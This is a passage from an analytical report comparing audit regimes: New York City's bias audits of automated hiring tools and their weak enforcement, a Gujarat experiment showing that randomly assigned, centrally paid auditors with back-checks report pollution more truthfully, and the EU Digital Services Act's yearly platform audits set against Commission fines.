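Auditors sometimes struggled to get real data. The law places its duties on employers, but the vendor often holds the records. One interviewee told Groves and colleagues that vendors were among the biggest obstacles to compliance, and others had encountered non-disclosure agreements. Some clients had never recorded ethnicity or sex, and believed this meant their tool couldn't be biased. One client without data on sex assumed its applicants were half men and half women, like the national population. Auditors also reported that others in the trade still guess people's race from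 their names, which DCWP forbids.

An auditor could probably get a good result by choosing which data to include. DCWP lets auditors choose the period and region their data cover as long as they explain any limits, and one interviewee said it would be very easy to pick records that gave "stellar results". Auditors can also leave out categories with less than 2% of the data, because a few decisions would change their ratios a lot. Wright and colleagues found that employers had omitted 20% of ratios for this reason, mostly those of Indigenous groups.

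Even the way auditors calculated impact ratios varied. The rule requires them to divide each group's rate by the highest group's rate, so no ratio should exceed 1. But 54% of the audits collected by Gerchick and colleagues contained a ratio above 1, generally because the auditor had excluded some groups when choosing which one to compare with.

Wright and colleagues suggest that an improved law could set a minimum ratio, even if any number would be somewhat arbitrary. Such a detailed rule would finally attach some consequence to the ratio. But while auditors have this much freedom over data, a minimum of 0.8 would reward employers for finding the period, pool or test set that produced 0.81. The city would need to tighten the data rules first.

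### What applicants and researchers can find

The council expected publication to help job seekers, who could avoid companies with biased tools and so push employers towards fairer ones. The researchers had trained the Cornell students for the task, so they were better prepared than most applicants, but they still struggled to find the audits. Employers had put the documents in website footers, FAQs, drop-down menus and downloadable files, often among privacy notices and diversity statements. Of the documents that students thought might be audits, fewer than a third were.

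An applicant who finds an audit gets tables of ratios with little explanation. Some reports also include verdicts that the data can't support. Gerchick and colleagues describe an auditor that declared that tools had "passed" its standards although it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. They found no published audit in which this auditor failed a tool. No audit shows how fairly the employer's human recruiters choose, so an applicant who avoids a tool with a ratio of 0.75 may end up with a recruiter whose ratio is 0.6.

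Researchers and journalists can make better use of the figures, but only if they can find them. DCWP doesn't collect the audits, and some employers and auditors posted each new one at the same web address as the last, erasing the earlier results. Gerchick and colleagues, who saved their own copies, found 25 reports for 2023 but could identify a 2024 successor for only 13 of them.

Under one proposal, the city would run a central repository of bias audits. Employers would submit an audit in a standard, machine-readable format before using a tool, and keep old versions online. Each file would include the tool's version number and the dates of the data, so that readers could tell whether an impact ratio had improved or the auditor had chosen a different period. The repository would also give the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection a list of annual deadlines to enforce. It would not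 help identify employers that never submit an audit, so it would work best with a clearer definition of who is covered.

One auditor told Groves and colleagues that audits had also helped clients, by making them think about responsible AI and record information about their systems in a single document. Wright and colleagues suspect that the law does the most good by making employers measure a tool and ask whether they need it. The company that stopped using such tools for New York jobs may be an example, though nobody knows whether its hiring became fairer as a result.

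### How the city enforced the law

DCWP has relied mainly on complaints. These work less well for hiring software than for restaurants, where customers can see dirty tables. The required notice is often the only way applicants learn that a tool assessed them, so an employer that illegally omits it also prevents complaints. An applicant who suspects that an employer used a tool would still have to guess whether it mattered enough in the decision for the law to cover it.

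In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published an audit of DCWP's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, describes the audit in detail. Both work for DCI Consulting, which conducts bias audits under the law and so has an interest in how the city enforces it.

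The Comptroller's staff interviewed officials, read the agency's procedures and made test calls to 311, the city's complaint line. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the calls about hiring tools never reached DCWP. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. DCWP had received very few complaints and had not investigated why.

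Researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had found published audits from 32 companies. DCWP reviewed those companies and identified one problem. The Comptroller's staff then reviewed the same 32 and identified at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting. DCWP had not used its own workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office, so its single finding is weak evidence of whether the companies were complying.

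All 32 companies had published something, so the review began with the employers that had made the most visible effort and could not estimate how many others had failed to publish a required audit. Wright and colleagues had understood the law to give DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that DCWP has this power and has rarely used it.

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. The first point is weak, because an agency that seldom looks for violations, and that callers usually don't reach, will not see much evidence of them. The shortage of resources is a more serious defence. Deciding whether a tool is covered may require interviews, demonstrations and internal records from each employer. The council could reduce that work by simplifying the definition of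 a covered tool.

### What has changed since the Comptroller's audit

DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to clarify how to complain, train staff, track each complaint to its conclusion, monitor whether employers renew their audits every year, and consult the technology office. It also agreed to use interviews and demonstrations of the software in investigations. But it declined to study why complaints are so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to investigate fully the 17 problems the Comptroller identified.

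In August 2026, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, DCWP's public page on the law, provided some of the promised clarity. It listed three things people could report (no audit, no posted summary and no notice) and linked to an online complaint form, so they did not have to use the telephone line. The page had no repository of audits and no enforcement results, and it still carried a notice that enforcement "will begin" on 5 July 2023.

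DCWP has changed more than the law. Sam Levine, former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became commissioner in early 2026, after the agency had responded to the Comptroller. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a warning the law firm sent to clients in November, describes a larger budget, more staff and a new Research and Analytics Division. It lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*, a newspaper report from October 2026, also describes an AI strategy that emphasises enforcing existing laws. The council has ordered a study of how algorithmic and hiring tools affect employees, in *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026).

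No fine under Local Law 144 appears to have been made public since the Comptroller's audit, and the definition, the data rules and the lack of a repository seem unchanged. Levine could reverse one of the agency's refusals without waiting for the council by having DCWP ask the city's hundred largest employers which tools score their applicants and how much weight each score carries. DCWP could then compare the answers with the audits online. This would give the first real estimate of how many employers the law covers.

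## What a pollution experiment in Gujarat showed about paid auditors

In New York, the employer or vendor chooses and pays the auditor of its hiring software. Nobody can tell from the published reports how often this leads to lenient figures, because the city doesn't repeat the measurements. Economists have repeated them for pollution audits. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a randomised experiment with 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. About half the factories kept hiring their own auditors, and the rest had to accept an auditor whom someone else chose and paid. Proposals for auditing algorithms often borrow from older fields, and this experiment is some of the strongest evidence from those fields on what happens when the audited company pays the auditor.

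### A market for favourable reports

In 1995 farmers in Gujarat went to court because the state had failed to stop the dumping of industrial waste and sewage into an irrigation canal, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief by 3ie, which helped fund the experiment. The High Court responded by ordering highly polluting plants to have a yearly audit. The auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the plant's smoke and wastewater, and sends the readings to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

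Under its rules, the board recertified each audit team every two years, barred an audit firm from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row, and could withdraw certification for a false report. But the plant still chose the firm and negotiated the fee. Plants in the old system reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, although the required measurements at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all of them. Regulators, auditors and factory owners all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable, and the board reviewed them mostly as a formality.

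### How the experiment worked

The researchers and the board took all the plants subject to these audits in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They put 233 plants, chosen at random, into a new system for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 in the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report contained.
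3. Engineering colleges measured a random 20% of the readings again, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these repeat measurements back-checks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

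Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants in the old system, without telling the auditors that this might happen, so the researchers could compare reported with actual pollution in both groups. About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions at the plants again.

### What the auditors reported

Auditors in the old system reported far too many readings just below the legal limit. For particulate matter, the fine particles in boiler smoke, the limit is 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors placed 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of that limit, and only 7% above it. The back-checkers found 19% in that range and 59% above the limit. If the plants had been aiming for just under 150, the back-checks would have clustered there too, so the auditors must have been inventing numbers. They also missed some very clean plants,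 presumably because making up a reading below the limit is cheaper than taking a measurement.

The table compares the two systems. A standard deviation is a measure of how widely readings vary from plant to plant.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings that auditors put at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings that back-checkers found in that range | 19% | 14% |
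| Excess of reported over actual compliance, all pollutants | 29 points | 5 points |
| Auditors' average understatement, all pollutants | 0.30 standard deviations | 0.09 standard deviations |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, though the auditors still placed too many plants just under the particulate limit.

Several audit firms worked in both systems at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant in the new system than at a plant that was paying it directly. A stricter comparison, which sets each firm's readings against the back-checks, gives a result in the same direction, but it uses far fewer readings and isn't statistically significant. So the improvement can't have come from replacing worse auditors with better ones. All these firms were already accredited as competent, so accreditation alone would not have been enough.

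Each year, about 30% of plants in the new system submitted no audit, much as in the old system. Some had closed or were exempt, and others risked a penalty. New York has the same problem with employers that post no audit, and changing how auditors are chosen would not solve it.

### What the factories did

Plants in the new system cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. For biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of organic waste in water, one standard deviation was 203 milligrams per litre, and the limit was 30 milligrams per litre for plants whose wastewater received no further treatment. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the research network that ran the experiment, reports an overall reduction of 28%.

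Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to how the board punishes plants. When the board acted on a reading more than ten times the limit, it ordered or threatened closure or cut off the electricity over 70% of the time. For readings up to one and a half times the limit, it did so under 10% of the time, so a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest auditor. The average effect also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the old system. Capping the highest readings reduces the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14, though the researchers give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

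More inspections by officials had less effect. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a report to the funder, describes a parallel test in which retired board staff roughly doubled inspections, from two to four a year. The plants received more citations, but their pollution did not fall significantly in the preliminary analysis.

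The researchers tentatively put the cost of the new audits at $1,300 per plant, including pollution equipment, and the benefit at $7,300. They warn that the estimates depend on strong assumptions.

### Which parts of the package worked

The experiment tested the four parts as a package because 473 plants were too few to test each part separately. The main results therefore don't show whether random assignment would have worked without back-checks, or back-checks without the central pool.

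Weaker evidence suggests that two of the parts, the accuracy bonus and the back-checks, each had an effect of their own. When the bonus began in January 2010, the pollution that auditors reported at plants in the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations, relative to its trend and to the old system. The bonus probably caused the jump, but the researchers did not assign it at random, and something else could have changed that month. Late in the experiment, audit firms that had recently had a back-check began to report more accurately at plants in the old system too, apparently because they realised that someone might check them there.

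For the rest, Duflo and colleagues rely on economic reasoning. If nobody checks the work, an auditor can collect a higher fee and still invent the readings. If plants choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency remains valuable even with some checking. And if the fee doesn't cover the cost of taking readings, even a randomly assigned auditor will be tempted to skip them. The reasoning is persuasive, and it implies that a legislature adopting only one of the four parts shouldn't expect the effect of all four.

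The experiment also lasted only two years. Over a longer period the back-checkers might start to collude with the auditors, as the researchers acknowledge.

### What became of the reform

Gujarat adopted only some of the experiment's reforms. The board's leaders approved random assignment, set fees and back-checks in 2012, but a court had ordered the audits and did not approve the changes until 2015. Since then the board's software has assigned auditors at random, and plants have paid a fixed price. According to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, the new guidelines would also require someone to double-check the auditors' work. But in 2019, 3ie found that officials were still examining the reports themselves and had not hired academics to repeat measurements on site. The changes the board had approved also did not include the accuracy bonus. Back-checks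 and the bonus were the two parts for which the experiment had some separate evidence.

Officials gave no reason for the missing back-checks. 3ie suggests a shortage of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors. The board was short of staff. The Comptroller and Auditor General of India (CAG) records in *Other important issues*, a chapter of a 2022 report on air pollution, that the state cut the board's posts from 728 to 505 in 2018. The number of industrial permits the board had granted had more than tripled in twelve years.

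CAG also examined the audit reports of 26 large industrial units for 2017 to 2019, after the reform. It found mismatches between their air pollution readings and the figures from the board's own inspections and from continuous monitors. The chapter doesn't give the size of the mismatches, and correctly reported readings from different days can differ. A back-check within a couple of weeks would have made it much easier to tell false reports from ordinary variation. The public couldn't look for mismatches because the board did not publish the audits.

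The pollution boards of two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered Gujarat's model but made no changes. Neither state had a third-party audit system to reform, and in 2019 their factories still certified their own compliance once a year.

The national government has since required random assignment of auditors throughout India, under the Environment Audit Rules that the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued in August 2025. The rules leave fees to later guidelines, and their provisions on assignment, fees and conduct don't mention back-checks. Another clause still refers to audits that a project's own developer assigns, which is hard to reconcile with random assignment. Policy Circle's commentary *Environment Audit Rules 2025* calls for pooled fees and for regulators to repeat some of the audits. In March 2026 the government chose the National Productivity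 Council, a public body, to run the scheme. The council's *About Environment Audit Designated Agency* afterwards still described the application forms for auditors as "available soon".

### How other fields hire their auditors

Under Gujarat's old system, audited companies hired their auditors directly, which was normal. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues knew of no audit market that worked differently. Companies hire the accountants who examine their books, and most bond issuers pay the agency that rates them. One study they cite compared the ratings that two agencies gave the same companies. The rated companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the rated company seemed to have more business at stake.

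Reformers in finance have mostly tried to supervise auditors while leaving the choice of auditor to the company. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 put the auditors of American listed companies under a board that decides who may do this work, investigates auditors and fines them. Three former heads of the securities regulator also wanted to require companies to change auditors regularly, but the law did not include this.

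In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) surveyed audit systems in finance, environmental protection, health and other fields for lessons on designing algorithm audits. They found that the systems differ widely, so a legislature can't simply copy the accountants' model. They also concluded that audits alone are unlikely to hold the makers of algorithms to account, and that much depends on the surrounding institutions and on whether outsiders can meaningfully participate. Gujarat supports this conclusion. Before the experiment, the state had had compulsory audits, certified auditors and severe penalties for 13 years, yet the audit reports were still largely false.

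### Whether the findings carry over to algorithms

A factory's emissions have a legal limit, and a second team with the same instruments can measure them again. Many algorithm audits have no legal limit to check against and no measurement that a second team could repeat. New York, for example, sets no minimum impact ratio, and an auditor has to use judgment to decide whether a company manages its risks adequately. Two honest auditors may disagree about that, so a regulator could not fairly cut either one's pay over the difference.

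The best reply is that only one of Gujarat's reforms, back-checks, depends on measurement, and all it needs is a measurement that a second person can repeat. Random assignment and pooled fees work without one. Back-checks can be easier for software than for factories, because a boiler burns differently from week to week, while a model that scores applicants should give nearly the same results whenever an auditor runs it on the same data, provided the company has kept the model and the data. In New York, even recalculating the published figures would have exposed the many impact ratios above 1.

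When the back-checker draws a new sample, her result can differ from the first auditor's by chance, which limits what she can prove. In the housing allowance example, the auditor found that payment had stopped too early in 60 of 400 claims, or 15%. A second auditor who drew another 400 could easily get a figure up to five percentage points higher or lower. The back-check would therefore expose a report of only five such claims as false or careless, but not a report of 50. To catch an auditor who slightly distorts every report, a regulator would have to average many back-checks, as the bonus formula in Gujarat did.

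Splitting a judgement into narrow questions can also make it repeatable. In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, for example, researchers usually agreed when scoring the yes-or-no indicators. A regulator could have two auditors answer such questions about a company's records and investigate large differences. This would not work as well for a broad verdict, such as whether a company takes safety seriously.

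A back-check can't correct a badly chosen measure. New York's scoring rate can fail to show a large gap in who gets an interview, and a second auditor who followed the same rule would miss it too.

Random assignment also requires enough auditors. Gujarat had 34 to 42 audit firms at work in each year of the experiment, and their task was fairly standard, as are bias audits of hiring software. An auditor of a large and unusual AI system might need months to understand it, and few firms may be competent to try. For complex audits, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for longer than a year. A regulator could also choose the auditor from a short list, which would not be random but would still prevent the auditee from choosing. The scheme would also need permanent funding, since research funds supplied the pool that paid auditors in Gujarat. A fixed levy on the audited companies would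 work, as long as no company could change the amount by changing auditor.

The missing legal limit is a bigger obstacle to changing companies' behavior than to getting accurate reports. An auditor can report an impact ratio truthfully whether or not the law sets a minimum. But in Gujarat, the factories that cut pollution were the ones the board was likely to shut down, and those slightly over the limit barely responded. The audit law itself does not penalize a New York employer for an accurately measured ratio of 0.5.

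## Yearly audits of large online platforms in the European Union

The European Union's Digital Services Act combines documentation, impact assessment and external review in one yearly cycle for the largest online platforms and search engines. Each company must assess the risks its service creates, reduce them, hire an independent auditor to check whether it obeyed the law, and publish the results. The company chooses and pays the auditor, as factories in Gujarat once did. But the audit reports are public, and the European Commission, the EU's executive body, also investigates the companies, so outsiders can compare the auditors' conclusions with the Commission's.

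These duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The first audits covered 19 of them, including Facebook, Wikipedia and Google Search. Rijo (2026) reports in *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* that the Commission extended the duties to Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT on 31 August 2026, classing ChatGPT as a search engine. All three have until the end of December to comply.

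### What companies must do each year

| Article | Duty |
|---|---|
| 34 | Assess the service's systemic risks every year, and before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact on them |
| 35 | Take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks |
| 37 | Pay for an independent audit every year and answer the auditor's recommendations |
| 40 | Give data to regulators and to researchers whom a national regulator has vetted |
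| 42 | Publish the risk assessment, the measures taken, the audit report and the company's answer to it |

The Act names four groups of systemic risk: the spread of illegal content, damage to fundamental rights such as privacy and free expression, damage to elections and public security, and harm to public health, children or victims of gender-based violence. A company has to consider its platform's design as a possible cause, including advertising, moderation and the recommender systems that choose what each user sees.

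If the audit is not fully positive, the auditor makes recommendations. The company has one month to adopt an implementation report, in which it either accepts each recommendation or explains why it won't and what it will do instead. It must publish the documents within three months of receiving the audit, though it may remove confidential information. Published audits therefore describe fairly old conduct. Amazon's second audit covered July 2024 to June 2025, and most companies published their second audits in late November 2025.

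### How sure the auditor has to be

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out the rules for auditors. They must reach each conclusion with reasonable assurance, which means a high but not absolute level of confidence. To do this, they collect enough evidence to make a wrong conclusion unlikely, without checking everything.

Suppose a platform removes ten million posts a year and must give each author a reason. An auditor picks 59 removals at random and finds a reason for every one. If 5% of all removals lacked a reason, she would get this result only about one time in 20, so she can be roughly 95% confident that the true share is below 5%. But the share could still be 4%, which is 400,000 removals a year, and she has to decide whether that would count as compliance.

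An auditor can't use sampling to test compliance with Article 34 of the Digital Services Act, because whether a company has properly assessed its effect on elections is not a proportion she can estimate.

Under the 2024 rules, the auditor first works out where a wrong conclusion is most likely, then chooses methods for each obligation. A control-based test examines the company's own safeguards, such as a weekly search for missing reasons. A substantive test examines the results themselves, such as the 59 removals. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) found that auditors often combined the two but did not consistently disclose which test they had applied to which obligation. KPMG itself audits platforms under the Act, so the analysis partly describes its own field.

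The Act also requires auditors to be independent. An auditor must not have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must not sell it any in the 12 months after. The fee can't depend on the result, and an auditor has to stop auditing a company after ten consecutive years. These rules don't prevent a company from replacing an auditor whose report it dislikes.

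According to a summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the auditor can reach one of three conclusions on each obligation. The conclusion is "positive" if the company complied, "positive with comments" if it complied but the auditor has remarks or suggestions, and "negative" if it did not comply. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative.

### X and its two auditors

X, Elon Musk's social network, went through the whole cycle without changing much. The Commission designated it a very large platform in April 2023 and opened formal proceedings against it that December, partly over its handling of systemic risks. X hired FTI Consulting for its first audit, published in late 2024.

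Each audit covers dozens of obligations. KPMG charts auditors' opinions on 91 obligations. Twelve of these apply only to marketplaces, so an auditor of a social network might have to check nearly 80.

According to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025), FTI was the only first-round auditor to give negative opinions on risk management under Articles 34 and 35. It found basic gaps in how X had assessed the effects of its recommender system, moderation, advertising and use of data. X said it had assessed the data risks in a separate document but could not produce that document. FTI also declined to conclude whether X had kept the records supporting its assessment, because it could not verify that they existed.

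One of FTI's criticisms was that X had listed its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy only as a way to reduce risk. Under this policy, X leaves more borderline posts online but shows them to fewer people. FTI expected X to also consider whether leaving the posts up creates risk.

X refused to carry out the recommendations on risk management. Its implementation report argued that the Commission was still investigating, that the scope of the duties was uncertain, and that FTI's findings might conflict with the Commission's eventual decision. The Commission can overrule an auditor's reading of the law, so this is a fair reason to delay redesigning a moderation policy, though a poor one for not producing a missing document.

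For the second audit, published in late November 2025, X replaced FTI with the accounting firm BDO. BDO gave no conclusion on obligations that the Commission was investigating. KPMG counted no negative opinions on X's individual obligations that year, but BDO still gave a negative overall opinion because so many investigations were open. The auditor of Facebook and Instagram faced the same situation and gave no overall opinion.

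On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for the misleading design of its verification badges, an advertising archive that lacked essential data, and obstacles to researchers who wanted public data. Albert notes that the decision left the questions about systemic risk open.

Some European audit rules require companies to change auditors, and a change isn't suspicious in itself. But X, not the regulator, decided when to change and whom to hire. Readers of the second report could not tell whether the faults FTI had found were still there. The Commission could require a new auditor to report the status of each of its predecessor's recommendations.

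### Two rounds in numbers

Three accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. In the second round, only X and the Chinese marketplace AliExpress changed auditors.

| | First round, late 2024 | Second round, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services with a published audit | 19 | 23 |
| Negative overall opinions | 16 | 19 |
| Obligations rated positive | 72% | 79% |
| Obligations rated positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
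| Obligations rated negative | 11% | 6% |

The overall opinions are almost useless for comparing companies, because a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. A platform with 80 obligations and the average rate of 6% would receive about five. The share of negative conclusions is probably also a poor measure of how dangerous a service is to the public. Wikipedia, an encyclopedia run by a charity, was the only service without a negative conclusion in the first round, but it had the highest share in the second, at 23%, while X had none in that round. Part of Wikipedia's increase may be due to KPMG's counting method. Wikipedia's auditor gave one opinion for each article of the Act, and KPMG applied it to every obligation in that article.

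The fall from 11% to 6% is also hard to interpret. Some companies did correct faults, but the percentages exclude obligations on which the auditor reached no conclusion. They therefore also fall when an auditor goes from a "negative" conclusion to no conclusion, as happened at X.

Individual obligations are more informative. The table gives second-round results for five of them.

| Duty | Positive | With comments | Negative | No conclusion |
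|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess systemic risks (34.1) | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Consider the service's own design as a cause (34.2) | 41% | 36% | 5% | 18% |
| Reduce the risks (35.1) | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |
| Tell people who reported illegal content what was decided, and how to appeal (16.5) | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |
| Explain how the recommender system works (27.1) | 70% | 30% | 0% | 0% |

Auditors were strictest where they could check dates or count messages. The share of negative opinions on Article 16.5 rose from 15% to 43% in a year, and auditors also often faulted platforms for late answers to complaints and incomplete transparency reports. They seldom found a breach on systemic risk but often commented, mostly to ask for better paperwork, such as clearer policies and more formal records.

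Albert gives the example of the risk assessments that companies must make before launching a feature that could have a critical impact. TikTok had to withdraw a rewards programme from the EU after overlooking this requirement. The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search each recommended a clearer internal policy on when to make such an assessment. None of them said that a particular feature should have been assessed, which would have required the auditor to decide what counts as a critical impact.

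### Why auditors declined to judge

In the first round, auditors gave no opinion on the systemic risk duties of AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The Commission was investigating all four for possible breaches of those duties.

The auditors were following advice from the European Contact Group, an industry coalition that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO. Its position paper advises members, in many cases, not to give a conclusion on an obligation the Commission is already investigating, because the Commission may hold important evidence that the auditor hasn't seen. Albert suspects auditors also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them. He cites the legal scholar Daniel Holznagel, who doubts that the Act permits such refusals. As of December 2025, the Commission had not formally addressed the question.

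The argument about evidence is weak, because auditors rarely have every relevant document and reasonable assurance exists because certainty is impossible. FTI gave opinions on X while an investigation was open. The policy also keeps the auditor out of areas where a regulator already suspects a problem, for a long time. The Commission opened its case on Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, in April 2024 and reached preliminary findings on scam advertisements only in December 2026. Three rounds of audits had come due by then.

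Zalando's auditor cited another reason, insufficient evidence. In the second round, auditors for about half the services did not test most of the data access duties because the detailed rules took effect only after the audit period.

Even if the Commission accepts that auditors may withhold a conclusion during an investigation, it could require them to publish their tests and results. For example, a report that 12 of 60 scam advertisements stayed online for a week after users complained would not pre-empt any legal decision.

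### What the Commission found

By July 2026 the Commission had issued three fines under the Act, two of them over systemic risk.

| Service | What auditors had published on systemic risk | What the Commission found |
|---|---|---|
| Temu | No report by December 2025 | €200 million fine, May 2026: inadequate risk assessment |
| AliExpress | No opinion in the first round | €550 million fine, July 2026: inadequate assessment and mitigation |
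| Facebook and Instagram | No opinion in the first round | Preliminary breach, December 2026: scam advertisements |
| X | Negative from FTI, then no conclusion from BDO | €120 million fine, December 2025, on transparency; systemic risk left open |

The difference in method is clearest with Temu, a shopping platform. The European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) explains that Temu had based its 2024 risk assessment on general information about online shopping rather than evidence about its own site. An independent testing organisation bought products from Temu for the Commission. A very high percentage of the selected chargers failed basic safety tests, and many baby toys contained chemicals above legal limits or had parts that could choke a child. Customs data supported these findings. The press release doesn't give the percentages,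 and the testers chose the product categories, so the results don't measure the safety of everything on Temu. But they are evidence that Temu had underestimated how often its customers encounter illegal goods.

An auditor could have bought the chargers too. The test did not require a regulator's powers and would probably have cost very little compared with the audit.

The European Commission found that AliExpress's system for detecting illegal products did not work properly and that traders could evade compliance checks by listing goods in the wrong category. Its *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes failures in assessing and reducing risk. Corder (2026) reports in *EU hits AliExpress with a record 550 million-euro fine* that the fine covers conduct until at least June 2025. AliExpress called the fine disproportionate and said it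 did not reflect the company's improvements.

Comparing a platform's assessments from different years can show whether its measures are working. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes millions of scam advertisements that people in the EU saw billions of times. Meta had identified this risk, which remained largely unchanged through its first four yearly assessments. The Commission takes this as a sign that Meta failed to learn from experience. The findings are preliminary, and Meta can still reply before the Commission decides. An auditor who reviews only one year's documents could confirm that Meta had identified the risk and listed some measures, but miss that the measures were not working.

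Auditors did better on procedural duties. They often criticised how platforms handled reports of illegal content and users' complaints, and in November 2026 the Commission obtained commitments from Meta on both subjects (European Commission, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). First-round auditors also found faults in several platforms' advertising archives, and such faults were one of the grounds for fining X.

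The auditors did worse on researchers' access to data. None gave a negative opinion on this duty in the second round. Yet in October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok made public data too hard to obtain, and it later fined X partly for obstructing researchers. The auditors declined to judge this duty in 24% of cases, so they may have avoided the problem more often than they misjudged it.

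The share of positive opinions that are wrong is unknown. The comparison covers only a few cases, the Commission investigates services it already suspects, and nobody has checked a random sample of positive opinions in the way Gujarat's engineering colleges repeated pollution readings.

### Benchmarks, measurement and dependence

Companies write some of the criteria for their own audits. Amazon's auditor checked whether the company had complied with the Act and with "the benchmarks provided by Amazon". This is sensible for some duties, since the Act requires companies to answer complaints in a timely manner but does not set a number of days. Auditors can also object to a bad benchmark. But *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025), from the DSA Observatory, a research group at the University of Amsterdam, found auditors reluctant to interpret the law or to assess systemic risks meaningfully,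 especially those from recommender systems.

Public guidelines can reduce the problem. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on protecting minors, which aren't binding but are much more specific than the Act. Under them, for example, asking users to state their age is not enough. In the 2026 reports, which were still incomplete at the start of December, most companies compared their practice with the guidelines (Scott and Jahangir, 2026, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*). Pornhub again refused to verify ages across its site, arguing that this would drive people to less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI, rejected the argument and rated Pornhub non-compliant for the second year running. Most other systemic risks have no comparable guidelines.

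The risk assessments also contain few measurements that would show whether a risk is growing. TikTok said it had labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in the year to March 2026, about 70% of them automatically. Scott and Jahangir point out that it is unclear whether this was all the synthetic video on the platform. The labels would have covered nearly all such videos if TikTok hosted 80 million of them, but less than a fifth if it hosted 400 million. Checking a random sample of unlabelled videos would provide an estimate of the total.

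A risk assessment can also leave out the company's own part in a risk. In its 2026 assessment, X acknowledged that AI makes fake intimate images cheaper to produce, but treated the problem mainly as one of images made elsewhere. The Commission is investigating whether X's chatbot, Grok, generated such images. Two years earlier, FTI had objected to a similar omission concerning X's "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy.

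Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration* compared the first and second sets of assessments and found no substantive progress on elections. Both organisations campaign for stronger democratic safeguards and had recommended changes after the first round, so they were partly measuring whether companies had taken their advice. But the Commission's cases against Temu and Meta are based on similar complaints. According to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026), the Commission accepted a plan in October 2026 in which Temu promises a risk analysis specific to its platform, with "reliable metrics" to test whether its measures work. A month later, the Commission preliminarily found that Temu's measures against illegal products were also inadequate.

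Critics also fear that auditors will depend on a few very large clients. Google had five designated services in the second round and used Ernst & Young for its audit, so the firm could lose five audits if one client left. The evidence that this dependence makes auditors lenient is suggestive but mixed. X replaced a critical auditor with one whose industry group advised silence, yet Pornhub has kept an auditor that repeatedly fails it. Most auditors were also cautious in the first round, before they had any record of renewals to protect, so the vagueness of Articles 34 and 35 and the fear of liability probably explain part of their leniency.

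### Whether enforcement and researchers make up for weak audits

Defenders of the Act can reply that it never relied on auditors alone. Public authorities also enforce it, and the fines support this argument, since the Commission measured what Temu had not. The published documents also help officials. Scott (2025), in *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks*, describes how the Commission and national regulators used the first reports to list the most common risks across the EU.

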